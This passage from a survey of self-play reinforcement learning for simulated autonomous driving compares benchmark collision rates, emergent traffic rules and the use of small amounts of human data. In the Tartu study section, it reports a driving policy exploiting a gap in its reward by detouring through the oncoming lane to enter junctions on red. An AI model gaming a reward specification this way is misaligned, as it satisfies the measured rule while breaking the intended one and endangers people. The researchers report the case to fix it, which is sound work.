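Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. In nuPlan, there were 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. They attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian on a recorded path walked into the car while it was stationary or trying to get out of the way. In the other two, another road user had disobeyed a traffic light.

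In Waymax, the policy's car had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team blames about 104 on the benchmark's IDM vehicles, some of which swerved into the car. In 78 scenes, the car already overlapped with another road user at the start, usually a pedestrian. That leaves five collisions that the team considers both avoidable and the policy's fault, or one in about 8,800 scenes.

The team made these judgements about its own policy, but it published videos of the collisions so that others can check the judgements. The human replay's collision rate of 0.61% also supports the view that the benchmark itself causes many collisions. But whether a collision was avoidable depends on how far back one looks. A car that cannot escape when another vehicle swerves may have been able to take a safer position three seconds earlier.

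The explanation is less complete for CARLA. The team attributes 33% of infractions to gridlock among CARLA's own vehicles, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights, which leaves about three in ten unexplained.

### Three million kilometres among copies

Gigaflow's best-known safety figure comes from a different test, in which the trained policy drove among copies of itself. On average, a car travelled over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of simulated driving, before it hit anything or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

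The traffic in this test was much easier than in training. Each map had 50 drivers, all with the highest possible weights for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and stopping at red lights. None drove recklessly, and all would have acted the same way in the same situation. Every road user was at least 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians. The team also removed the random disturbances in the vehicles' movement, made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to the drivers, and let drivers make 15 decisions per second instead of the 3.3 in training.

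The Waymax results give an idea of how much the collision rate depends on the other drivers. The 44,097 scenes last 8 seconds each, which adds up to 98 hours. The policy had 187 collisions, or one every 31 minutes. The team considers five of them avoidable, or one every 20 hours. Among copies of itself, the policy had one incident every 17.5 years, so even the avoidable collisions in Waymax were nearly 8,000 times as frequent. The comparison is rough, because Waymax scenes contain labelling errors and are probably harder than average driving. Still, the 3 million km figure is very weak evidence of how often the car would crash among human drivers.

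Copies of one policy can also settle on habits that people don't share. If two copies always move to their own left when they meet in a narrow street, they pass each other safely. A human driver who moves to the right instead ends up directly in front of the policy's car.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62, although a simple script controlled the pedestrians. Recorded human behaviour scores 0.72, the best imitation model in the comparison scores 0.66, and a policy that keeps everyone stationary scores 0.50. Gigaflow's score is good for a system that has never observed a human driver, but its traffic is not a close substitute for human traffic.

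### What more training can and cannot fix

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) also trained a policy from random weights by self-play, but with far less compute than Gigaflow. The policy has only about 50,000 parameters, and training took 24 hours and 2 billion steps on one graphics processor. The reward has just three terms, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The training world contains more human data than Gigaflow's, because each agent starts where a recorded road user started and has to reach where that road user ended up.

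On 10,000 new Waymo scenes, an average of 99.81% of agents reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. But the scenes last only nine seconds, many agents hardly have to move, and there are no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The team estimates that its agents crash about once every 10 km and describes Gigaflow as far more robust.

Gigaflow trained on 500 times as many steps and also placed its goals differently. In the recorded scenes, fewer than 2% of agents had a goal behind them. When Cornelisse and colleagues put goals behind the agents in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of the agents reached them. Another 15 minutes of training on the same 13 scenes raised this to 100%, but it isn't clear that the agents had learned to turn round in other scenes. Gigaflow scatters its goals over the whole map, so its agents regularly practise U-turns and three-point turns during training.

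*CounterPlay* (2026) offers evidence that more of the same training is not enough. It starts with a reward-conditioned policy that still failed to yield properly or got stuck after 100 billion steps of self-play. Another billion steps of ordinary training changed its score on interactive scenes by no more than half a point. The paper's method goes back to a moment before a failure, looks for a driving style that would have succeeded, and teaches it to the policy. With the same budget, the policy trained this way scored almost 8 points higher than with ordinary training, averaged over eight kinds of traffic.

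However, a billion extra steps adds only 1% to the training this policy had already received. Gigaflow's policy mastered many skills only between 100 billion and a trillion steps. *CounterPlay* therefore makes a good case for its method, but does not show what ten times as much self-play would achieve.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach by adding 30 minutes of human driving data.

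### Pedestrians that can turn on the spot: SHRED

Gigaflow models pedestrians as very small vehicles that move by the same bicycle model as cars, so they have to walk in an arc to turn round. Their reward also encourages them to follow a lane. *SHRED*, from the company Applied Intuition, also starts from random weights and learns by self-play, but it gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own motion models, actions and rewards. All three types share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each has separate parts for memory and for choosing actions.

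Pedestrians in *SHRED* can turn on the spot, stop at once and move at up to 3 m/s. They lose points for being on the road outside a crossing, but the penalty varies, so some jaywalk. Cyclists get a small bonus for riding near the edge of the road. Vehicles have a reward based on Gigaflow's, but the random weights for collisions and for leaving the road range from 2 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, so crashing always carries a substantial penalty. The collision penalty doubles if a vehicle hits a pedestrian.

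*SHRED* scored 0.631 on the Waymo realism test and Gigaflow scored 0.619, but the difference is small and the two systems differ in many ways. A version of *SHRED* that used the same motion model, reward and network parts for all road users is a more useful comparison, and it scored only 0.604. Treating each type of road user separately therefore seems to help, and vehicles benefited more than pedestrians or cyclists.

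The researchers also tested the policy as a planner on InterPlan, a benchmark that extends nuPlan with situations such as jaywalkers, roadworks and accident sites.

| Planner | Official 80 scenes | All 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| *SHRED* | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| *SHRED*, vehicles only | 54.2 | 66.7 |
| Best rule-based planner | 63.7 | – |

The vehicle-only version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. It did much worse on the 80 official scenes, which focus on difficult interactions, but only 3.5 points worse on the full set. This result fits the idea that a car learns to deal with pedestrians by training with ones that react to it. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of reactive pedestrians from that of adding cyclists.

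*SHRED* removes the need to script pedestrians, but it requires other expert knowledge, because people have to decide how pedestrians move and what they want. Some of this knowledge comes from human data, since the researchers set the sizes of road users and the comfort limits from Waymo recordings. They acknowledge that right-of-way customs may not emerge if the reward doesn't include them, and they have not tested the policy on real roads.

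### The expert knowledge Gigaflow still needs

People supplied knowledge to Gigaflow at four of the seven entry points. The policy receives a privileged state with exact lanes, traffic lights and distances to the goal. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few on-board sensors could supply this, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play from simulated images instead. The actions and the bicycle model limit acceleration and steering. The reward has ten terms, and people chose the range of every random weight. They also designed the training world, including the maps, the short red lights and the drivers who brake for no reason.

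No expert knowledge entered Gigaflow through a starting policy, demonstrations or run-time checks. CaRL's CARLA version uses expert knowledge at the same four points as Gigaflow, but it trains with scripted traffic and staged emergencies. Gigaflow replaces both with copies of the learner.

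## Which traffic rules self-play learns and which it breaks

Gigaflow's reward has no term for right of way, yet its policy scores well on three benchmarks. The scores don't show which traffic rules the policy follows, because each combines many aspects of driving into a single number. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu examined the rules one at a time. They trained policies by self-play, watched recordings of the policies' violations and built test scenes for particular rules.

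### A real city map and a smaller budget

The team wants to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city. The map includes roundabouts, junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes, and residential streets where drivers yield to traffic from the right. The team followed Gigaflow's general method but used a different simulator, PufferDrive, and changed so much of the set-up that the study is not a strict replication.

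| | Gigaflow | Tartu study |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Variants of eight CARLA maps, 136 km of road | One city, 436 km of lanes |
| Learning drivers per world | Up to 150 | 32 |
| Pedestrians | Learn by self-play | Follow fixed paths |
| Network size | 6 million parameters | About 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 or 57 years, depending on the network |
| Response to steering and acceleration commands | Varies, and the driver observes how | Varies, but the driver doesn't observe how |

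The reward has eight of Gigaflow's ten terms, leaving out those for reversing and time, and most weights are again drawn at random for each driver. A waypoint is worth 0.25 points instead of 1. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s ranges from zero, when the collision weight is zero, to 2 points at the highest weight, which is the value of eight waypoints.

No reward term covers stop signs or yield signs. The map marks both with the same kind of line. The team treated every such line as a yield line because yield signs are much more common in Tartu, and they did not want the car to stop there unless it had to let another vehicle pass. A reward for yielding would also require a general way to decide whether a car has yielded, which the team has not found.

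Two types of network were trained, Deep Sets and a Transformer. Deep Sets processes each nearby object separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature, so the order of the objects doesn't matter. It also has a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. The Transformer compares every object with every other, but uses information only from the current moment. Each network trained for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The Transformer is slower, so it gained 57 years of driving experience in that time, compared with 630 years for Deep Sets.

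### A driving score of 30 instead of 93

On CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, the two Tartu policies, Deep Sets and the Transformer, had driving scores of 30 and 29, while Gigaflow had 93. Deep Sets completed only 56% of the average route, while the Transformer completed 84% but committed more infractions. Without any infractions, the Transformer would have scored at most 84.

The cars failed to finish mainly because they took a wrong turn (45% of the scenarios) or got stuck (17%). Wrong turns were common where stationary vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. Some cars stopped halfway through a tight turn although there was room to complete it. The team suspects that such turns were unfamiliar because their policies, unlike Gigaflow's, had never trained on CARLA's maps.

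The smaller networks may also have contributed, but size made little difference in the team's early experiments. More driving experience did not make up for the type of network. Deep Sets had eleven times as much experience as the Transformer, but on Waymax it collided in 4.32% of scenes, compared with 2.20% for the Transformer and 0.43% for Gigaflow.

In CARLA, the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Its low score there comes more from missed turns and broken traffic rules than from crashes.

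### 117 stop signs

The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the car did not need to interact with anyone, for example because it was turning right while another vehicle approached from the right. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

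The policy therefore usually stopped when another vehicle made it necessary, and ignored the sign when nothing was coming. Its reward encourages this because a full stop takes time, and a policy that receives the exact positions of surrounding vehicles gains nothing from stopping at an empty junction. A human driver whose view is blocked has more reason to stop.

### How the policy got round a red light

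The team also examined 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. They estimate that about 84% happened because CARLA and the training simulator define the violation differently. In training, a car loses points if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red, so a car that has just cleared the line when the light changes loses none. CARLA counts a violation if that car has not yet fully entered the junction.

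In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the policy exploited a gap in the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line that crosses the lane entering the junction and ends at the middle of the road. A car can therefore swing into the oncoming lane and enter the junction on red without touching the line.

The reward also penalises this detour for going against the lane's direction. With the highest weights, which the team used for testing, the penalty is about 0.25 points per second. Two seconds in the oncoming lane therefore lose 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the red line. Waiting avoids both penalties but delays the next waypoints. For drivers with the lowest wrong-way weight, the detour's penalty is almost zero. The same network controls all of these drivers, so it may have learned the detour at low weights and kept some of that behaviour at high ones.

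The policy had learned the rule in its reward, which was to avoid touching a red line. Traffic law forbids entering the junction on red, so a driver who goes round the line breaks the law but not the learned rule. The team suggests also penalizing driving through a junction while the light is red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since as far as they know it models the lights and the penalty in a very similar way.

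### Turning lanes, yield lines and crossings

To find out which rules had emerged without a reward, the team built scenes on the Tartu map and watched the Transformer drive them.

In 128 scenes, the car had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane. It changed to the correct lane in all but one. Before right turns it usually moved over early, but before left turns it changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds before turning. The reward has no term for choosing the correct lane, but the map probably helped, because the training waypoints follow a lane network that connects two lanes only where a car may legally drive from one to the other.

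The cars learned to settle who goes first, but yield lines had almost no effect on the outcome. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

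At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. If the pedestrian was already walking, it gave way in 85% of scenes, mostly by passing behind the pedestrian, and crossed in front in the other 15%. Training taught the car to avoid hitting people, but not to stop for them out of courtesy. It could not have learned this from the simulated pedestrians, because they walked along fixed paths whatever the car did.

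### Relying on the other driver

The yield-line test had no collisions because both cars ran the same policy. A human on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait. If a car running the policy pulls out instead, the human has to brake.

The policy's failures in CARLA show this reliance on cooperation. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The car and the oncoming vehicle stopped in time but then stayed stuck. Three of the car's 15 collisions with vehicles happened in the oncoming lane while it was passing. In 11% of 56 failures on Waymax, the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

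Collisions during training also depended heavily on the other driver. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of pairs include such a driver when weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). When one driver was this reckless, the other driver's caution made little difference to the risk. The random weights therefore produced the intended mixture of drivers, but cautious drivers did not learn to protect themselves fully from reckless ones.

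### Cars that respond differently to the same command

In the training simulator, a command to steer by 10 degrees may turn the wheels by 9 to 11 degrees, depending on the car. Acceleration also varies by up to 10% either way. The policy doesn't observe either variation, or how slippery the road is. Policies trained without the hidden variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

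A one-degree difference in steering can put a car almost 2 m off course by the end of a right-angle turn, more than half the width of a typical lane. A car with 2.8 m between its axles follows a circle with a radius of 15.9 m if its wheels turn by 10 degrees, and 17.7 m if they turn by 9. A policy gets little practice in correcting such errors if it trains only with a perfectly predictable car, whereas training with thousands of slightly different cars forces it to adjust to the car's actual path.

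This variation also reduces the expert knowledge needed about the vehicle, because engineers only have to know a range that contains its response to each command, rather than the exact response. The 10% range worked for CARLA's simulated cars, but the team has not yet tested it on a real car.

### A hundred billion steps with the same kind of driver

The Tartu policies had varied traffic but much less experience than Gigaflow. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, from May 2026, tested the opposite combination, extensive training without varied driving styles. Its benchmark uses 2,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, half of them random and half unusually interactive, with features such as crossing paths, close encounters and dense traffic. The tested policy drives one car, and one of eight traffic models controls the other vehicles.

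The benchmark counts a collision as the policy's fault if, for example, its car drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. Being hit from behind doesn't count unless the car was changing lanes. The table shows the rates for a policy trained for 10¹¹ agent steps with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. SMART is an imitation model trained to predict human traffic. The aggressive and cautious drivers come from a separate reward-conditioned policy.

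| Traffic | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy with the same simple reward | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Replay of human drives | 21.2% | 9.5% |

Each test had 1,000 scenes, so the first column corresponds to 5 collisions in self-play traffic and 40 among IDM vehicles, a difference too large to be chance. The high rate among replayed human drivers is harder to interpret, because recorded vehicles don't react to the car.

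The policy collided far more often among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. Unfamiliar traffic seems to cause more collisions than aggressive traffic. A policy with a simple reward drives assertively, so aggressive drivers probably resemble those in its training. Among cautious drivers, it may move as if a gap were about to open when the other driver is hesitating.

More training did not solve this. In tests at intervals up to 10¹¹ training steps, the policy's collision rate in self-play traffic stayed close to zero, while its rate among IDM vehicles stayed about ten times as high and did not fall steadily. The gap was even larger for a policy trained with a complex reward that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. A more detailed reward for the policy's own driving evidently does not prepare it for drivers who behave differently.

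Self-play at this scale can therefore improve a policy's driving among its copies without making it safer around other drivers. The benchmark provides less evidence on whether reward conditioning helps, because it includes no measurements of a reward-conditioned policy's collisions over the course of training. The Tartu results suggest that random reward weights alone are not enough. Deep Sets trained with them for about 2 × 10¹¹ steps and still collided in 4.32% of Waymax scenes with IDM traffic. That figure includes collisions that were not its fault, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.0% in the table.

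The paper's own solution is a hybrid planner that brings back hand-written rules. PDM, a rule-based planner, first proposes 15 possible movements. If PDM's scoring rejects all of them, the hybrid planner simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. In interactive scenes with IDM traffic, this reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the car reached its goal in only 67% of scenes instead of 80%.

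### Necessities and conventions

Some traffic rules follow from physics, and a learner can discover them from collisions alone. For example, a car that follows too closely will hit the car ahead when that car brakes, in any country and in any simulator with realistic motion. Other rules are conventions, which work only because everyone follows the same one. If we mirror a simulated town so that everyone drives on the left, every driver earns the same reward as before. The learner therefore cannot work out which side to drive on from a reward for reaching goals without crashing.

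In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) found that simulated drivers trained through self-play learned some traffic rules and broke others. The drivers earned points for reaching a destination quickly and smoothly and lost them for colliding or leaving the road. On maps of real junctions, they kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for recorded human drivers. The paper's safe distance assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so it is shorter than the distance RSS requires.

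The drivers also developed conventions. Eight cars at a junction all kept to the right. On a motorway, the faster cars gathered in the right-hand lane, the opposite of the custom in countries that drive on the right. The drivers received each traffic light's state as one of three numbers, without a colour or a meaning. They learned to stop at one number and go at another, and the researchers had to watch each trained policy to find out which number it treated as red.

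Drivers also partly learned right of way. The car that reached a junction first left it first about 85% of the time. However, training maximised the total reward of all drivers, so letting someone else go first could increase that total. In Gigaflow and the Tartu study, drivers learn from their own rewards, and waiting increases a driver's own reward only if it prevents a collision or a penalty.

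Whether a rule emerges also depends on how well the drivers can see. In the 2020 experiments, drivers followed lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of their distance measurements were missing at random, but they no longer learned well when three-quarters were missing. They obeyed traffic lights more when their perception was poor or traffic was dense, because a driver needs the signal when it can't see whether crossing on red is safe. The Tartu drivers had perfect information about nearby vehicles, which may be one reason they ignored yield lines. The Tartu team plans to add hidden objects and detection errors, mainly to match the limits of real sensors, and this would also test whether the lines become useful.

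Poor visibility gives drivers a reason to follow some right-of-way rule, but it doesn't favor the one humans use. Self-play might instead produce a rule that the car behind the yield line goes first.

What is physically necessary can also depend on how other people drive. For example, whether it is safe to pull out depends on whether the approaching driver will slow down. The simple-reward policy in the benchmark had learned to avoid collisions, but only with the kind of driver it had encountered in training. A policy can therefore learn to keep a safety margin, but it needs realistic traffic to learn how large that margin should be.

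Someone has to supply the conventions. *SHRED* does this through its reward, which penalises jaywalking. A penalty works for rules that a program can check, such as not crossing a line on red, although the detour through the oncoming lane shows that the check must be precise. For rules that are hard to define, such as yielding, the Tartu team suggests learning from human driving data.

### What people supplied in Tartu

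The Tartu study used expert knowledge at four of the seven entry points. The policies received exact positions, speeds and lanes. People designed the vehicle model and chose how much its steering, acceleration and grip should vary. They wrote the reward terms and set the ranges of their weights. The training world came from a detailed city map, with scripted pedestrians and randomly changing lights. The policies started from random weights, without demonstrations, and had no run-time checks to stop them from driving round a red light.

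## How much human driving data helps: from full imitation to thirty minutes

Recordings of human drivers show conventions such as yielding, but full imitation needs a lot of data and suffers from distribution shift. Reinforcement learning can correct the shift, which leaves the question of how much human driving data the learner still needs.

### Forty demonstrations per manoeuvre

In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2021) taught a simulated car to turn left across heavy traffic and to drive through a roundabout. A person first used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of the roundabout and two sets of 40 for the left turn, one cautious and one aggressive. These recordings were finished before training began, whereas collecting demonstrations through expert takeovers requires the expert to watch throughout training.

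An imitation policy π_E learned from the recordings. A second policy π then learned by trial and error, with the reward

r̄ = r − α D_KL(π ‖ π_E).

The basic reward r is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The weight α is 0.002, so the learner can depart from the imitation policy if doing so earns enough reward. In a second version, a Lagrange multiplier limits the divergence to 0.8, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

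Forty drives cover few of the situations that the learner gets into early in training, so the imitation policy has to indicate when it is unreliable. It combines five networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. If two networks output speeds of 2 and 8 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the combined output is 5 m/s with a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) = 3.2 m/s. This broader distribution leaves the learner more room to explore. The final policy succeeded in 84% of roundabout tests with five networks and 72% with one.

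The table shows success rates over 50 test drives. SAC, the baseline without demonstrations, received a small bonus for speed because it learned poorly without one.

| Method | Cautious left turn | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, 40 demonstrations | 70% | 36% |
| SAC, no demonstrations | 78% | 74% |
| Divergence penalty, 10 demonstrations | 70% | 60% |
| Divergence penalty, 20 demonstrations | 80% | 78% |
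| Divergence penalty, 40 demonstrations | 96% | 84% |

Ten demonstrations gave worse results than none, so a poor imitation policy can hold the learner back. Forty were enough to beat both imitation and SAC. If the human's roundabout drives took about 37 seconds each, as the imitation policy's successful ones did, forty of them total just under 25 minutes. But the learner learned only one manoeuvre from them, and the recordings included decisions such as "change to the left lane", which ordinary driving logs do not contain.

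In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo used far more data, taken from a large log of real driving. They added reinforcement learning to imitation to make the policy more robust in difficult scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues group it with hybrid methods that typically still get most of their training signal from human recordings.

### A pinch of human data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues reverse these proportions by getting nearly all the experience from self-play and using a few recordings of human driving to keep the policy close to human habits.

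A reward only for arriving safely doesn't determine conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. Gigaflow set some of these conventions with extra reward terms. Here the reward is 1 for getting within 2 m of the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

Training has two stages. First, an imitation policy learns from 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They come from Waymo's cars while an expert human was driving. This policy, the anchor, then stays fixed. In the second stage, a new policy starts from random weights and learns by self-play with PPO. Training minimises

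L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))],

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ is the anchor, o is what a road user observes, and λ = 0.075. The average E covers situations that the learner itself gets into, so the anchor influences it even where no human in the recordings has been.

For example, the anchor may assign a 70% probability to waiting at a junction and 30% to going. If the learner waits with 60% probability, the divergence is 0.02 and the penalty is negligible. If it waits with only 5% probability, the divergence is 1.5, which adds 0.11 to the loss. The learner can still choose to go, but the reward for going has to outweigh the penalty.

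The policy trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Waymo's full training set contains 52 days of driving by its own cars, 2,500 times as much as the anchor used.

### Fewer collisions, but not more successful drives

The next table shows results on 10,000 new Waymo scenes in which the policy drove one car and everyone else followed their recorded paths. A successful drive reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

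| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the share of successful drives hardly changed because the car left the road more often. The data therefore improved how the policy behaves towards others more than how often it completes the task. For comparison, SMART, the imitation model of human traffic, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% after training on the full 52 days.

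The collisions also became milder. Without human data, about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With a regularised policy, about one of 62 did.

Part of the explanation may be that the regularised policy did not rush to the goal. The goal is the recorded driver's position at the end of the clip, up to nine seconds after the start. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, reaching it is worth 0.40 points at the start if the car takes nine seconds and 0.68 if it takes 3.8. The policy without human data took 3.8 seconds on average, and the regularised one took 6.4. In videos, the regularised policy also kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections.

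These results are encouraging for driving conventions that were not written into the reward, but the policy observes lanes, road edges and other road users, not traffic lights or signs. It therefore has no direct way to learn what a red light means, however much human driving it copies. The tests also used recorded or simulated drivers, and the team leaves open how well the results carry over to real roads.

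### More maps or more human data

The team also varied the number of recorded scenes used to build the training world. From each scene, the simulator takes the map, the starting positions and the goals, but not the movements in between. The table gives the share of drives that succeeded among recorded traffic in the 200 most interactive test scenes, each driven ten times.

| Training scenes | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
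|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.425 | 0.361 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.886 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.935 |

With 100 scenes, 30 minutes of human data raised the score by 12 points. The gain shrank to about 2 points with 50,000 scenes, but human data still nearly halved at-fault collisions on the harder scenes, from 4.9% to 2.6%. SMART, trained on the full data set, had a rate of 2.7% on the same scenes, so the clear lead over imitation on random scenes disappears on the harder ones, at least for at-fault collisions.

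Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the improvement down each column to the variety of maps, which helps the policy generalise to new roads and to human traffic. They do not explain why three hours of data did worse than 30 minutes in every row but the last, even though the anchor trained on three hours drove better by itself, with a success rate of 54% against 37% for the 30-minute anchor. A more confident anchor may restrict the learner more at the same λ, but they did not test this. Chance may also play a part, because the paper lists only one random seed for training, and the published margins of error, about one point at most, match the variation expected between test drives. The table is therefore good evidence that a little human data helps, but not that 30 minutes is the ideal amount.

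The benefit also depends on the traffic, and is evidently largest when the other vehicles drive like humans. When IDM vehicles replaced the recorded ones in the same 200 scenes, training on 50,000 scenes gave a score of 0.893 without human data and 0.890 with 30 minutes of it. The human data reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, but with 10,000 training scenes they rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.5%.

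The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor copied, but the 50,000 scenes come from 125 hours of recordings. Each scene shows where real road users started and ended up. These start and end points contain much less information than a full demonstration and are cheaper to collect, but they still place cars on the correct side of the road and give them sensible destinations.

### SPACeR: a traffic model as the anchor

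*SPACeR*, published in 2025 by a team at Applied Intuition and several universities, uses a much stronger anchor. Its reference model π_ref is a version of SMART trained on Waymo's recordings, with extra training in closed-loop simulation. The reference model takes the whole scene as input and outputs a separate probability for each road user's next move. The self-play policy observes only its surroundings and has about 65,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the reference model.

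The human model, π_ref, affects training in two ways. The first is an extra reward, α log π_ref(a|s), for each action the policy takes. An action that the human model gives a 20% probability loses 1.6α points, and one with a 1% probability loses 4.6α. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which has the two distributions in the opposite order from the 30-minute method.

The divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. If the reference model waits at a junction with a probability of 70% and the policy with a probability of 99%, the divergence is 0.31 in the order *SPACeR* uses and 0.78 in the order the 30-minute method uses. *SPACeR* mainly penalises a policy for doing things that people rarely do, while the 30-minute method mainly penalises it for rarely doing things that people often do.

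The divergence penalty mattered more than the extra reward. In one set of experiments, plain self-play scored 0.70 on the Waymo realism test. Adding only the extra reward gave 0.69, and adding only the penalty gave 0.73. The team's explanation is that human drivers have several reasonable choices in most situations, so favouring the most likely ones makes the policy less varied without making it much more realistic. With the penalty in place, the reward for reaching a goal was unnecessary. Removing it raised realism slightly, to 0.74, which fits the observation that goals encourage policies to hurry.

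In the main comparison, *SPACeR* scored 0.741 for realism, plain self-play 0.710 and the reference model 0.766. Human-Regularized PPO, an earlier method with a simpler imitation anchor, scored 0.716. *SPACeR*'s small policy is slightly less realistic than the large reference model, but it simulates traffic almost ten times as fast and reacts better to other vehicles, with fewer collisions.

A weak reference model was almost as useful as a strong one. With a version that had only 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of 0.636, the policy still reached 0.732. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues found that an anchor trained on thirty minutes of data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. An anchor apparently needs to capture only roughly how people drive, because the policy learns the rest through self-play. The two results are not interchangeable,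 though, because a small model trained on a huge data set may capture more about rare situations than any model trained on 200 clips.

Cornelisse and colleagues also criticise the main *SPACeR* experiments for replaying recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the human influence came from the anchor. In a separate *SPACeR* experiment that controlled all types of road user, realism for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 0.648 with plain self-play to 0.729 with the anchor, so the anchor does help without the replays.

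### NOMAD: a new city without new demonstrations

Even a small set of recordings can be burdensome if developers need a new one for every city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy can learn human driving habits from one city and the rest from the map of another, using a method called NOMAD.

The team first trained an imitation policy on driving recordings from Boston. They then built a simulator of Singapore from a lane map, speed limits and estimates of traffic density. A simple program placed vehicles on the lanes and gave them goals. Starting with the Boston weights, the team trained the policy in this simulator by self-play for a billion steps, with small penalties for drifting from the Boston policy. The reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road.

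| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation policy | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Replay of human drives | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges cover several versions of the policy saved during training, some more realistic and others more successful. A car counts as successful if it reaches its goal, even if it collides with something on the way.

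Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of drives to 0.9%, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. So the Boston policy's main weakness was unfamiliarity with Singapore's roads, which a map can remedy. More self-play in Boston helped much less.

Without the Boston recordings, a policy that learned by self-play in Singapore from random weights still reached nearly all its goals, but it drove less realistically, especially in its speed and acceleration. Adding human recordings from Singapore to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

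The Singapore policy at first kept to the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. After training on the Boston map, it kept to the right. It most likely learned this convention from the map, which includes the direction of traffic.

Maps do not show other local customs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in driving culture remain hard to capture. The same policy drove all the vehicles in the main tests, so the tests did not cover mismatched customs, such as a Singaporean driver expecting a courtesy unknown in Boston. The results support easier adaptation to new roads more strongly than adaptation to people with different driving customs.

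### Learning from a mediocre driver

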